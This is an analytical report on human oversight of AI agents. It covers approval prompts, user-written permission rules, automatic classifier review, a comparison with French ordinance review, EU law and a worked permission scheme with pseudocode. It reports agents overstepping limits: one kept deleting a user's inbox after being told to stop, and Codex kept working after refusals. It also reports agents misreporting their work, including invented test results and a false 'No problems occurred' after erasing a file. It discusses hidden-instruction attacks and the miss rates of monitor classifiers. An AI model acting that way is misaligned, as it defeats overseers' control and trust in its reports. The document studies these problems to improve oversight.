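If people tire of answering prompts, they could make the important decisions once, before the agent starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this idea in a preregistered experiment, with the hypotheses and analysis plan filed before the data came in.

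The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, and the other seven, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

One group approved or refused every action. In the automatic mode, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participant. The last group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

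| | Approval of every action | Automatic mode | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreaching actions approved when shown | 40.3% (96 of 238) | 46.1% (142 of 308) | 66.8% (133 of 199) |

The rules gave the weakest protection. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action (95 percent interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automatic mode, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

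Writing rules could raise the approval rate in the last row of the table without making anyone more willing to approve, because participants in the rules group saw only the actions for which they had chosen "ask". Suppose ten people face a request to read their private messages, and four of them object. If all ten see the prompt, six approve, which is 60 percent. If three of the four objectors write a "never" rule, only seven people see the prompt and six approve, which is 86 percent, although nobody has changed their mind.

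The main result on blocking avoids this problem by counting all seven overreaching actions for every participant, including actions that a "never" rule stopped. But it compares three complete designs, so it can't show which feature of the rules weakened the protection. Yan also recruited some people only for the rules group after the initial random assignment. Excluding them gave a similar result but left only 16 people in that group.

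Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they mostly postponed the decision. In this group, 148 overreaching actions went through, 133 of them because the participant approved them at the prompt.

Participants sometimes approved actions they had said the agent should never take. Before the simulated day, everyone answered questions about example actions. In 56 cases, someone in the rules group said the agent should never do a particular thing, chose "ask" for that category, and later received a prompt for that action. They approved it in 24 of those cases. The action may have seemed more reasonable in context, or refusing may have been harder than stating a preference.

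Someone with these habits might not notice a problem. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, with no reliable differences between groups, even though the rules let more overreach through. Those who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each.

### A refusal that works

Even if a person examines a request properly and refuses it, the refusal matters only if the agent waits for it and obeys. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that if an agent keeps working while a request is pending, a refusal may arrive after later steps have already relied on the refused action.

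 It recommends placing human checkpoints where a decision can still change the outcome.

Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and continued after the researcher told it to stop. The instruction was only text for the model to follow, and no other software enforced it.

Agents can also look for a way around a refusal. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex while debugging a program. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. It may have found a harmless alternative, but Trębacz and colleagues point out that developers optimise the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle.

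One difficulty is that "deny" is ambiguous. If a shop owner refuses to let an agent email a customer about a disputed invoice, the owner may object to the wording, to email, or to any contact with that customer. An agent that sends a text message instead has obeyed only the narrowest reading. Salerno and colleagues recommend separate ways to refuse a single action and to rule out a whole approach.

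### The agent as author of the record

An approver who depends on the agent for information can't judge it independently. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes this point about current designs, in which the agent's own system determines how its work appears to the user. The paper also describes automation bias, in which people accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and anchoring, in which they are more likely to agree with a decision if they see it before making their own. An approval prompt encourages both because it presents a finished choice and asks for agreement.

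In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues watched twelve employees of a large technology firm work with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser and displays a log of its steps. The participants ran three tasks at once. Together with the agent, they got 16 of 31 completed attempts wrong, including ten of twelve attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In one attempt to order a pizza, the participant read and believed a log that listed three items in the cart, when the cart contained only two.

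The file-damage reports contain more serious examples. Where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted to the harm, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68 percent of cases, apologised in 21 percent, and gave a false account, such as invented test results, in the other 11 percent. One agent reported "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. In nearly four out of five of these cases, a user who relied on the agent's account would not have learned of the damage. The collection consists of failures, so it doesn't show how often agents misreport their work in general.

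A clearer presentation of the agent's account may even lead people to miss more errors. In a second study with twelve people, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three summaries of finished tasks. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had looked reasonable. People found the most errors with a summary that set out what the task required.

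A third study, again with twelve people, tested a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The samples are very small, but the result suggests that users' speed and confidence are poor measures of how well a display works.

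### Who answers for an approval?

Researchers have studied accountability the least of the five conditions. Participants in these experiments risked nothing by approving a bad request, and no experiment varied whether they would have to explain their decisions to anyone.

The best indirect evidence comes from the survey by Salerno and colleagues, in which 30.8 percent of respondents said they were more careful with permissions at work than on personal projects. This may have been because colleagues and managers would ask questions afterwards, or because the files were more valuable. Work also brings deadlines, which push people to be less careful.

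Programmers can make someone answerable for a change to shared code by submitting it as a pull request, a proposal that a colleague can review on the record before anyone merges it. According to Amplifying, a site that tracks coding agents, only 3.5 percent of the merged pull requests it attributed to Codex had a recorded review on GitHub. People may have read the other 96.5 percent without leaving a record, and someone working alone has no colleague to ask. In the practitioner survey, 73.9 percent said they manually reviewed an agent's changes. But if a change without a recorded review causes harm, GitHub won't show a reviewer who can explain why it seemed acceptable.

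A recorded click has the opposite weakness, because it shows who clicked but not what they examined. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues call the result of poor displays "an illusion of accountability". An employer who finds an employee's approval in the log may blame the employee for a command nobody could have understood from the prompt.

### What people do catch

Human approval still stops some harm. In Yan's experiment, the people who judged every action blocked about six in ten of the actions that overreached. They also distinguished between requests. Of 34 people, 30 allowed an unrequested call to the airport, which many people would consider harmless, but only seven let the agent announce publicly that the user was travelling.

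The experiments give very different estimates of how much people catch.

| Study | Bad requests among those shown | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Anthropic, coding prompts | 1 in a whole session | 13.6% |

People may be worse at spotting bad requests when these are rare, as luggage screeners and proofreaders might expect. The studies also differ in other ways. For instance, Yan's descriptions were in plain language, while Anthropic's testers had to recognise a dangerous command. But bad requests are usually rare in real work, so the higher figures probably overstate how well human approvers catch them.

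People also seem to save their attention for what matters. In the practitioner survey, 76.6 percent said they checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain wider privileges, and 63.6 percent did so when a request was unexpected. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections may concern how to do the job rather than whether it is safe, but they show that people will read and refuse a proposal about something they understand and care about.

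Frequent approval may also reflect trust that an agent has earned. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* describes an Anthropic study of Claude Code in which new users let the agent approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40 percent. Anthropic called this a "steady accumulation of trust". Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They may have moved from checking each step to watching for signs of trouble.

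Watching an agent less closely once it has proved reliable is a sensible way to supervise routine work, and 31.8 percent of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they did this. It protects less well against a hidden instruction in an invoice, because a hundred successful days are little evidence of how the agent will respond to its first attack. Salerno and colleagues also warn that repeated approvals can come from habit, fatigue or deadlines. A program that learns from such approvals may infer preferences that the user doesn't have.

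Wang and colleagues argue that some requests are ambiguous in ways no model can resolve, because only the user has the missing information. This is another reason to keep asking people. Only the shop owner may know that a late payer is an old friend whose business has just burned down. That knowledge helps the owner decide whether to send a reminder, but it doesn't help them judge a shell command.

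### What better design can mend

Uninformative prompts are the most promising problem to fix. A prompt can show the exact action, the user's original limit and the earlier steps that matter, taken from a record the agent can't alter. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people gave far fewer unsafe approvals when the screen showed these facts than when it showed the short description. The detailed screens also took about twice as long to use and required more mental effort. If a company put that much detail into every trivial prompt, users might switch prompts off.

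Designers can therefore ask for approval less often and at a better moment. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that holds an agent's changes separately until the user commits them. The user can review the net changes at the end of the session instead of approving commands one by one. The file system records which files changed, so the user doesn't need to trust the agent's summary. YoloFS still prompts the user before certain sensitive reads, because a user can't undo the leak of a password.

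Researchers tested YoloFS on eleven tasks with hidden harmful side effects. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the agent mistook the harmful changes for part of the task, but YoloFS kept them on hold so the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. The tests don't show whether a tired user would have rejected the three harmful changes.

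The volume of work to review is harder to deal with. OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work* reports that by May 2026, 25.6 percent of sampled individual users had given Codex at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours. A final review replaces many small interruptions with one large examination, and users may have delegated the work because they had no time for it. Better summaries help only if they include the right decisions, and the low scores in the test by Sun and colleagues suggest that software often can't identify them.

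Speed causes a similar problem. Making the agent wait for each decision would give people time to think, but would remove much of the benefit of using one. If it doesn't wait, a reviewer may be examining the morning's work while the agent builds on it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this oversight saturation and notes that it can persist for a long time before a failure reveals it. Meanwhile, reviewers may lose the skills they need because they no longer do the work themselves.

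Independent records can only partly solve the problem of agents writing their own reports. The accounting service's records can show that the supplier's bank details changed, when, and which program changed them, but not whether anyone telephoned the supplier. For claims about the world outside the software, the owner must either trust the agent or check with another source, which may take as long as the original task.

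Approvers sometimes lack the expertise to judge an agent's work, however clearly the system presents it. Suppose an agent reorganises the shop's accounts and applies a different rate of VAT to refurbished cameras. Even if the owner reviewed the old rate, the new rate and every affected invoice, they might still need an accountant to say whether the change was right.

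## Review by courts, advisers and software

The French government must ask the Conseil d'État for an opinion on every draft ordinance. Once an ordinance is in force, the people it affects can challenge it in court. Neither check depends on a vote in Parliament, so together they may offer some protection when nobody debates ratification.

### What the opinion examines

The presidents of the five advisory sections describe the procedure in a review published by the Conseil d'État (2025). One member, the rapporteur, questions the officials who prepared the draft about its aims, practical effects and legal risks. The rapporteur then writes an alternative version and justifies the changes article by article. The section debates this version with the officials and votes if its members disagree. The section rarely has more than three weeks to review a draft, even if ministries have worked on it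 for a long time.

Doutriaux (2010), a member of the Conseil d'État, writes in *L'examen par le Conseil d'Etat des projets de loi* that the section checks whether the draft complies with higher-ranking law. It also looks for drafting faults, such as a word used in two senses or a missing transitional rule. Finally, it considers what French lawyers call administrative merit, meaning whether the chosen measures suit the government's aim. It might object, for example, that officials could not be ready by the planned date. It does not judge the political aim. Members remove unlawful provisions from their version, but if a provision is merely unwise, they usually advise against it and leave the choice to the government.

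The Conseil d'État's opinion does not bind the government. In 2010 it advised against a general ban on covering the face in public, but the government went ahead with its bill. Parliament passed it, and the Constitutional Council upheld the ban, except in places of worship open to the public.

The government may reject the advice, but it can't avoid review by rewriting the text afterwards. Each provision of a published ordinance must match either the government's draft or the version the Conseil d'État adopted, and a breach is a ground for annulment. The architects' professional body relied on this rule when it challenged an ordinance, but the argument failed because the minister produced a copy of the advisory section's text and the Conseil d'État found no provision that differed from both versions.

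In the emergency act of March 2020, Parliament exempted ordinances from every consultation required by a statute or regulation. The Conseil d'État therefore held that the government had not needed to consult the civil service's joint council about compulsory leave. The government still had to seek the Conseil d'État's own opinion, because the Constitution requires it.

### A secret opinion

Members of Parliament normally can't read the opinion on an ordinance before they vote to ratify it. Only the government may release it, according to the deputy Boudié's *Rapport sur la proposition de loi organique* (2026), and otherwise it stays secret for 25 years. Since 2015, governments have published the opinions on most bills, but usually not those on bills to ratify ordinances. The opinion on the customs ratification bill was published.

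Boudié proposed making it compulsory to publish the expert opinions on almost all bills, and the National Assembly's law committee adopted the proposal in May 2026. It would cover ratification bills but not ordinances, as the Conseil d'État's *Avis sur une proposition de loi organique* (2026) points out. Members could then read the opinion on a one-sentence ratification bill, but not an opinion on the hundreds of articles it ratified.

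Secrecy may help the government get frank advice, but it also makes the advisers' work hard to assess. The government needed an opinion from the Conseil d'État's advisers before issuing the works-council rules of April 2020. A year later the Conseil d'État, sitting as a court, annulled the rules for exceeding the enabling act. Outsiders can't tell whether the advisers missed the problem or warned ministers who went ahead anyway.

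### Can legal review replace a vote?

When a court annuls an ordinance for exceeding its enabling act, it enforces Parliament's choice, even if Parliament has since lost interest in the subject. How well court review replaces a vote depends on how much Parliament decided at the start. Parliament allowed almost no substantive changes to the customs code, so a lawyer can check most of what it wanted by comparing the old and new texts.

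The senators who rejected the reform of the senior civil service in 2021, by contrast, objected to the reform itself. A finding by advisers and judges that every article was lawful and well drafted would not have answered that objection, because only an elected body could decide whether France should have the reform.

Lawsuits also need a claimant who knows about the rule and thinks it is worth challenging. Unions had members, lawyers and a strong interest in works councils. A rule that costs a million people one euro each might go unchallenged, even if it is clearly unlawful.

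Checks on AI agents have the same limits. Software can compare an agent's action with what the owner asked for, and an affected customer can report a mistake. If the owner never said whether late payers should get a friendly or a stern reminder, neither check can show which the owner wants.

### Software that approves in the user's place

The closest counterpart to the Conseil d'État's prior opinion is a second AI model that reviews an agent's actions before they happen and, unlike the Conseil, can block them. Anthropic made this review the default for Claude Code on several plans in August 2026 and announced in October that it would do the same in most of its Claude apps.

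The system lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder without review. A classifier model checks riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests, against more than twenty rules and the user's request. As Anthropic explained in March 2026, the classifier first runs a quick check that errs towards blocking. If that check flags an action, the classifier checks it again with more careful reasoning. A blocked agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system refers the matter to a person.

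The classifier is instructed to read permissions narrowly. If a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of some code, the agent is not allowed to delete the copies on a shared server, because the user may have meant only those on their own computer.

OpenAI's Codex works inside a sandbox that limits its access to files and the internet. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation says that when Codex needs to go beyond those limits, a separate reviewing agent can decide in the user's place whether to allow it, based on the user's intent, the surroundings, the security policy and the likely impact. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* adds that the reviewer can approve even a high-risk action if the user has authorised it clearly enough. OpenAI reports that sessions using this reviewer stop for human approval about 200 times less often than those in manual mode.

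Published error rates for Anthropic's system vary greatly from test to test. The highest comes from a stress test built around ambiguous instructions. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, on besthub.dev, summarises that test.

| Test of Anthropic's system | Bad actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real actions that overreached, and 10,000 ordinary ones (Anthropic) | 17% | 0.4% |
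| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data (Anthropic) | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Dangerous commands also shown to 1,053 paid testers (Anthropic) | 11% | Not measured |
| Attacks designed by Apollo Research, after Anthropic improved the system (Anthropic) | 7% | Not measured |
| 253 actions on ambiguous tasks (besthub.dev) | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The 17 percent comes from so few actions that the true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A request to clean up a proposed code change, for instance, does not authorise the agent to overwrite the code's shared history. The French government made a similar mistake with works councils when it treated permission to deal with a subject as permission for a particular measure.

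The researchers deliberately placed forbidden targets next to permitted ones, so the 81 percent is not an estimate for ordinary work. The test does reveal a gap in the system's design, though. The published figures imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions were of kinds that never reach the classifier, such as edits inside the project folder. Even a perfect classifier would therefore have missed more than a third of the bad actions in that test. Anthropic skips such edits because users can review them later through version control, which records every change, but this only helps if somebody does the review.

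False alarms matter too, because bad actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and 20 of them overreach. At the rates in the first row, the system would stop about 17 of the 20, but also about 40 harmless actions. If it sent every block to the user, most of the interruptions would be unnecessary, and the user might start to dismiss them.

### Would the reviewer make the same mistakes?

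The main objection to automatic review is that the reviewer may be too similar to the agent. OpenAI has one Codex agent review another, and Anthropic uses one of its Claude models to check Claude. If both models have learned to treat a destructive command as routine, the reviewer will approve the agent's mistake. A malicious document could also mislead both models.

Yan describes a version of this problem in a program that sorts agents' tools by their consequences. A model does the sorting by reading the name and description that each tool's maker supplies. A dishonest maker could describe a tool that deletes files as harmless, or hide instructions to the model in the description. On 100 tools, many chosen to be difficult, the model agreed with human reviewers about the main type of action 90 percent of the time, but Yan did not test it against deliberate deception.

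Anthropic reduces the risk by showing the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and hidden text in a document can't reach it directly. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier caught less overreach when it also saw the withheld material. Hiding the user's messages as well made it miss even less overreach, but it then blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

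This would help only partly against the thief who hid instructions in the camera supplier's invoice. The classifier doesn't receive the invoice, so the white text wouldn't reach it, and it might block the new bank details because the owner had never mentioned them. But if the owner had told the agent to "update supplier details from the latest invoices", the change would look authorised, and the classifier couldn't determine whether the account number came from the supplier or the thief.

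Some evidence suggests that a reviewer can help even when it resembles the agent. Trajectory Labs, a testing company hired by Anthropic, attacked OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding agents with hidden instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 19.03 percent of the attacks with full access and no reviewer, and 5.83 percent with Auto-review. Against three Claude models, 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded without automatic review and none succeeded with it, so the reviewer had little to stop. Anthropic had a stake in the comparison, and OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

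Unlike a human reviewer, software also doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, it blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, and the rate didn't change with the length of the session. At each review it can examine all the earlier messages and actions in the session, which a busy owner would be unlikely to do.

People's mistakes also overlap with the software's. The software missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those, or 5 percent. They refused 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands overall, so the ones the software missed were also harder for people to recognise. Adding these testers to the software would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. Specialists working on their own systems might catch more, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

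Another complaint is that users can't see how automatic decisions are made. Salerno and colleagues cite a comparison of five commercial agents by Michael and Roesner, who found that automatic approval offered limited transparency and control. This resembles the secrecy of the Conseil d'État's opinions, but the French justification, that secrecy keeps advice frank, doesn't apply because a classifier's decisions won't change if the owner reads its reasons. The owner should be able to see what the classifier reviewed, what it decided and why. A company may reasonably keep some detection rules from the public so that attackers can't design around them.

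### Samples and second reviewers

An owner who can't examine everything can examine a random sample. Suppose an agent leaves 400 lasting results in a month, and the owner checks 40 of them. If eight of the 400 are wrong, the chance that the sample contains at least one is

1 − (360/400 × 359/399 × … × 353/393) ≈ 57%.

If only one is wrong, the chance of finding it is 10 percent. Sampling is therefore good at revealing recurring faults, especially over several months, but it can't reliably find a single disastrous mistake.

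Even if the owner checks 60 random results and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5 percent. The accounting service, not the agent, should choose the sample, and it should include results that the automatic reviewer approved with high confidence. The owner can also plant a few harmless mistakes to test whether the people checking the sample are paying attention, as airports do when they add images of weapons to luggage scans.

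Some actions are too serious to check only by sampling. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter limits on irreversible tasks, and distinguish results that software can verify from those that need expensive human judgement. A program can easily confirm that each of 400 prices rose by exactly 5 percent. A new bank account for a supplier needs human review, because a mistake could cost thousands of euros and the shop's records can't show who owns the account.

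For such an action, the owner could require approval from a second person. If two reviewers each miss 40 percent of bad requests and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 16 percent. But two people who read the same misleading message tend to make the same mistake, and the second may relax after seeing the first approve. Giving them different tasks is better. The bookkeeper could compare the request with the invoice while the owner telephones the supplier on a number from an older record. Neither should see the other's answer before giving their own.

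### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classifies as high-risk, including those that select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that sends payment reminders would not normally be high-risk, but one that assesses which private customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments might be.

Under Article 14, the maker must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, detect problems, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

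Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each action, so sampling and automatic review can form part of a lawful arrangement. They are not enough on their own, because the Act requires oversight by people. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with an exception for some police, migration and border uses.

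Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 14 would start to apply to uses such as recruitment and credit on 2 August 2026, and to AI in certain regulated products on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A company should check the current consolidated text of the Act before relying on any of these dates.

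### Letting affected people object

The AI Act's oversight duties concern the people who run a system. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives some rights to people affected by automated decisions. Article 22 restricts decisions that a machine makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. If a company may make such a decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

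A company can't necessarily escape Article 22 by adding a person who clicks "approve". In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. The court held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it, even though the lender makes the final choice.

A payment reminder is probably not significant enough for Article 22, but the shop should still let its customers object. A customer might receive weekly reminders for an invoice she has already paid. The shop should tell her in each message that software sent it and give her a way to reach someone who can correct the accounts. It should stop sending her reminders while that person investigates. French judges can similarly suspend an administrative act before they rule, if the matter is urgent and the act's legality is in serious doubt.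 Without such a power, a claimant may win only after the harm is done, as the unions did over works councils.

At the shop, neither the person nor the model that approved the reminders should decide her complaint, though the model may help to collect the records. The Conseil d'État has a similar problem because it both advises on ordinances and judges them. Under rules that Doutriaux describes, a member who helped to prepare an opinion may not judge a challenge to the same text. Claimants can ask for the names of those who took part in the opinion, and the judge who prepares the case has no access to it.

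When a French court annuls an ordinance, the annulment applies to everyone, whereas a complaint to a shop usually helps only the customer who made it. If the agent overlooked a customer's payment because it came from an account in her husband's name, it has probably sent other customers wrong reminders for the same reason. The shop should look for those customers without waiting for each one to complain.

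## A worked permission scheme for one agent

The shop owner's agent produces a few lasting results a week. An agent that maintains a company's cloud servers works day and night, and most of its results, such as open firewall ports, scheduled restarts and new servers, stay in place until someone removes them.

Suppose the company names one engineer to review the agent's work, and a deputy. The engineer grants the agent permission to keep the web servers running and up to date from 9:00 on Monday to 9:00 on Tuesday. It may restart and update servers, start new ones and change firewall rules. It must ask before enlarging a disk, because cloud platforms generally don't let customers shrink one. It may not delete data or change anyone's permissions, including its own. The filing deadline is 10:00 on Tuesday, and the engineer has until 10:00 the following Tuesday to decide what stays.

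### Six states

| State of a result | What it means | What ends the state | French law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granted | The result is in force and the agent can still change it | The grant ends | Copied |
| Expired | The result is in force but the agent can't change it | The agent files it, or the filing deadline passes | Copied |
| Filed | The result is in force and awaits a decision | The engineer decides, or the decision deadline passes | Changed: filing alone does not keep the result |
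| Amended | The engineer's corrected version is in force | The engineer confirms it, or the decision deadline passes | Copied in part |
| Ratified | The result stays | The engineer reopens the decision | Copied, with less protection from challenge |
| Lapsed | The system has suspended the result | The engineer ratifies or deletes it | Changed: the engineer can easily restart it |

At 11:20 on Monday the agent opens a port so that a monitoring program can reach the servers. The new firewall rule takes effect at once, like an ordinance on publication, and the agent can correct it until the grant ends at 9:00 on Tuesday. After that it can't, even if the engineer has given it a new grant for Tuesday. This copies the French bar on amending ordinances after the delegation period. The grant would end early if the company changed the agent's model or tools, whereas a French delegation survives a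 change of government.

The agent then files the rule by asking the engineer to keep it and explaining why. This requires permission to send a request, but no access to the servers. In France the government writes both the ordinance and the memorandum that presents the ratification bill to Parliament, but here the cloud platform, not the agent, writes the record of what the agent did, including the exact rule and the time. The agent can add a note, which the engineer sees separately from the record because it may be wrong.

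The scheme differs most from Article 38 in that the rule can still lapse after the agent has filed it. It follows the stricter Article 74-1 here because software would rarely miss a filing deadline.

On Thursday the engineer sees that the rule admits traffic from any address and narrows it to the monitoring program's address. As in France since 2008, correcting a result doesn't ratify it, so the engineer must also ratify the narrowed rule. Unlike in France, the corrected version lapses if nobody does. Once the engineer ratifies the rule, the system stops requesting confirmation. The engineer can still reopen the decision, and a colleague whose program the rule breaks can still complain on any ground, including some that French ratification would rule out.

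If the engineer refuses the rule, the system removes it. If the engineer does nothing, the system closes the port but keeps the text of the rule. A single decision can then restore the rule, which is not true of a lapsed ordinance.

### The rules as pseudocode

```
START GRANT g
    require scope, end time, reviewer, deputy,
            both deadlines, list of essential types
    if any field is blank: refuse

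AGENT CREATES RESULT r UNDER g
    platform writes the record of r
    state(r) = GRANTED

GRANT g ENDS   (time is up, task is done, engineer revokes it,
                or company changes the agent's model or tools)
    end every credential issued under g
    for each r under g: state(r) = EXPIRED

AGENT FILES r BEFORE THE FILING DEADLINE
    attach the platform's record and the agent's note
    state(r) = FILED          # the decision deadline stays the same

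ENGINEER DECIDES ON r
    if r has changed since the screen loaded: show it again
    change: apply the change;  state(r) = AMENDED
    keep:   state(r) = RATIFIED
    refuse: remove r

EVERY WORKING DAY AT 10:00
    for each unratified r that has missed a deadline:
        if r is essential:
            leave it running, call the deputy,
            start no new grant until someone decides
        else:
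            suspend r;  state(r) = LAPSED;  tell the engineer
```

The check before each decision applies the idea of commit-time authorization to the reviewer, because a "keep" covers only the version the engineer saw. Permissions lapse at 10:00 on working days so that someone is present if a lapse causes trouble. French law has no equivalent of the list of essential types, which the engineer writes and the agent can't change.

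### What fits into three hours

As an illustration, if the agent leaves 40 lasting results a day and each takes four minutes to review, the engineer needs 160 minutes. If it leaves 400, the engineer needs almost 27 hours. Reviewing faster wouldn't be enough, because even at 35 seconds each, roughly what volunteers took with the detailed screens tested by Hossain and colleagues, 400 results would take almost four hours.

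Suppose the engineer has three hours a day for this, and must also decide whether to renew the agent's grant each time it ends. The share of results the engineer can review is

(*T* − *kd*) / *nm*,

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. Here *T* is the time available, *k* the number of renewals a day, *d* the time each renewal takes, *n* the number of results and *m* the time each result takes. Without any renewals, the engineer can review 180/1,600 of the 400 results, which is 11.25 percent, or 45. The other 355 would lapse a week later, however good they were. Under Article 38 all 355 would stay in force, however bad they were.

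If each renewal takes three minutes, shorter grants reduce the share further:

| Length of grant | Renewals a day | Minutes spent on renewals | Results reviewed | Share of 40 | Share of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1 | 3 | 44 | 100% | 11% |
| 4 hours | 6 | 18 | 40 | 100% | 10% |
| 1 hour | 24 | 72 | 27 | 68% | 7% |
| 15 minutes | 96 | 288 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

With hourly grants, the engineer can no longer review even 40 results a day, and someone has to renew the grants through the night. With 15-minute grants, the renewals alone take almost five hours a day.

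Software can issue short grants without a human approving each one. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes that the owner set a small baseline of permissions and a wider envelope. Within the envelope, the agent can lease extra permissions for short periods. Each lease draws on a budget that refills over time, and more powerful permissions use more of it, with example weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. If the budget runs out, the owner receives one combined request.

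The price also rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination. One such combination is exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and the ability to change things or send information out. The price is multiplied by 1.5 if the agent's session has one of the three and by 3 if it has two, and the software always refuses the third. The server agent reads error messages that outsiders can influence, and it changes servers, so it couldn't also read customer records in the same session. Returning a permission doesn't reset the count, because the agent may remember what it read. Parkinson and colleagues haven't tested the design. An administrator chooses the weights, which aren't estimates of likely harm.

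Leases reduce the number of renewals, but the company must still deal with 400 results. Suppose 240 of them are temporary, such as extra servers for a busy evening, and are removed automatically within a day. Another 120 are security updates from a list the engineer has approved, which software can check. The log should record these as approved in advance, not as ratified. The engineer needs 160 minutes to review the remaining 40. After that and one renewal a day, the engineer has 17 minutes left, enough to check four randomly chosen updates from the 120.

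If the company can't sort the results this way, it could cap the agent at 44 lasting results a day. The engineer could then review everything, but the agent might reach the cap during an outage.

### A missed filing

At 2:00 on Tuesday the agent's program crashes after making twelve changes, and nobody restarts it before the filing deadline. The system finds the twelve changes in the platform's record. At 10:00 it suspends those that aren't essential and tells the engineer, who can restore the good ones. This interrupts some useful changes, but it prevents any change from staying in effect just because the agent failed to report it.

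The scheme misses changes that the platform didn't record. If the agent logs in to a server and adds a job to the server's own scheduler, the platform's log may show the login but not the job. The company could forbid direct logins, or compare each server every night with a saved description of how it should be set up.

### Approval in bulk

On Friday afternoon the engineer has 45 results waiting, selects them all and clicks "keep". Microsoft, promoting an AI tool for access reviews, says that long lists with little context lead reviewers to approve everything without checking. The French labour bill of 2022 had a similar fault, because it put 21 ordinances in one article.

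The scheme can let the engineer make one decision for several results only if their settings and effects are identical, such as the same restart schedule on ten servers. A port open to the internet would need its own decision. The scheme could also limit the number of results on screen at once to what the engineer has time to review.

This scheme doesn't help if the engineer clicks "keep" 45 times without reading. At two seconds each, the clicks take a minute and a half instead of three hours. The system can report the speed to a manager, but forcing the engineer to wait four minutes before each click would only waste time. The company would have to give the engineer more time or give the agent less work.

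### Renewal by habit

After a few months the engineer renews the grant every morning without looking at it. Some existing software makes this easy. In Microsoft's access reviews, periodic checks of who still needs access, a reviewer who chooses "Don't know" leaves the access in place. If reviewers don't respond, the administrator chooses whether the software leaves the access unchanged, removes it, approves it or follows its own recommendation.

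The grant ends if the engineer doesn't answer or doesn't know whether to renew it. The renewal screen lists the permissions the agent used in the past month and drops the rest unless the engineer adds them back. This could remove many permissions. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which accounts and programs on several cloud platforms used only 1 percent of their permissions.

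Frequent use doesn't prove that a permission is still needed, though. Suppose the agent restarts a server every night because a faulty program slowly fills its memory. The thirty restarts on the renewal screen will look like a reason to keep the permission, when the company should repair the program.

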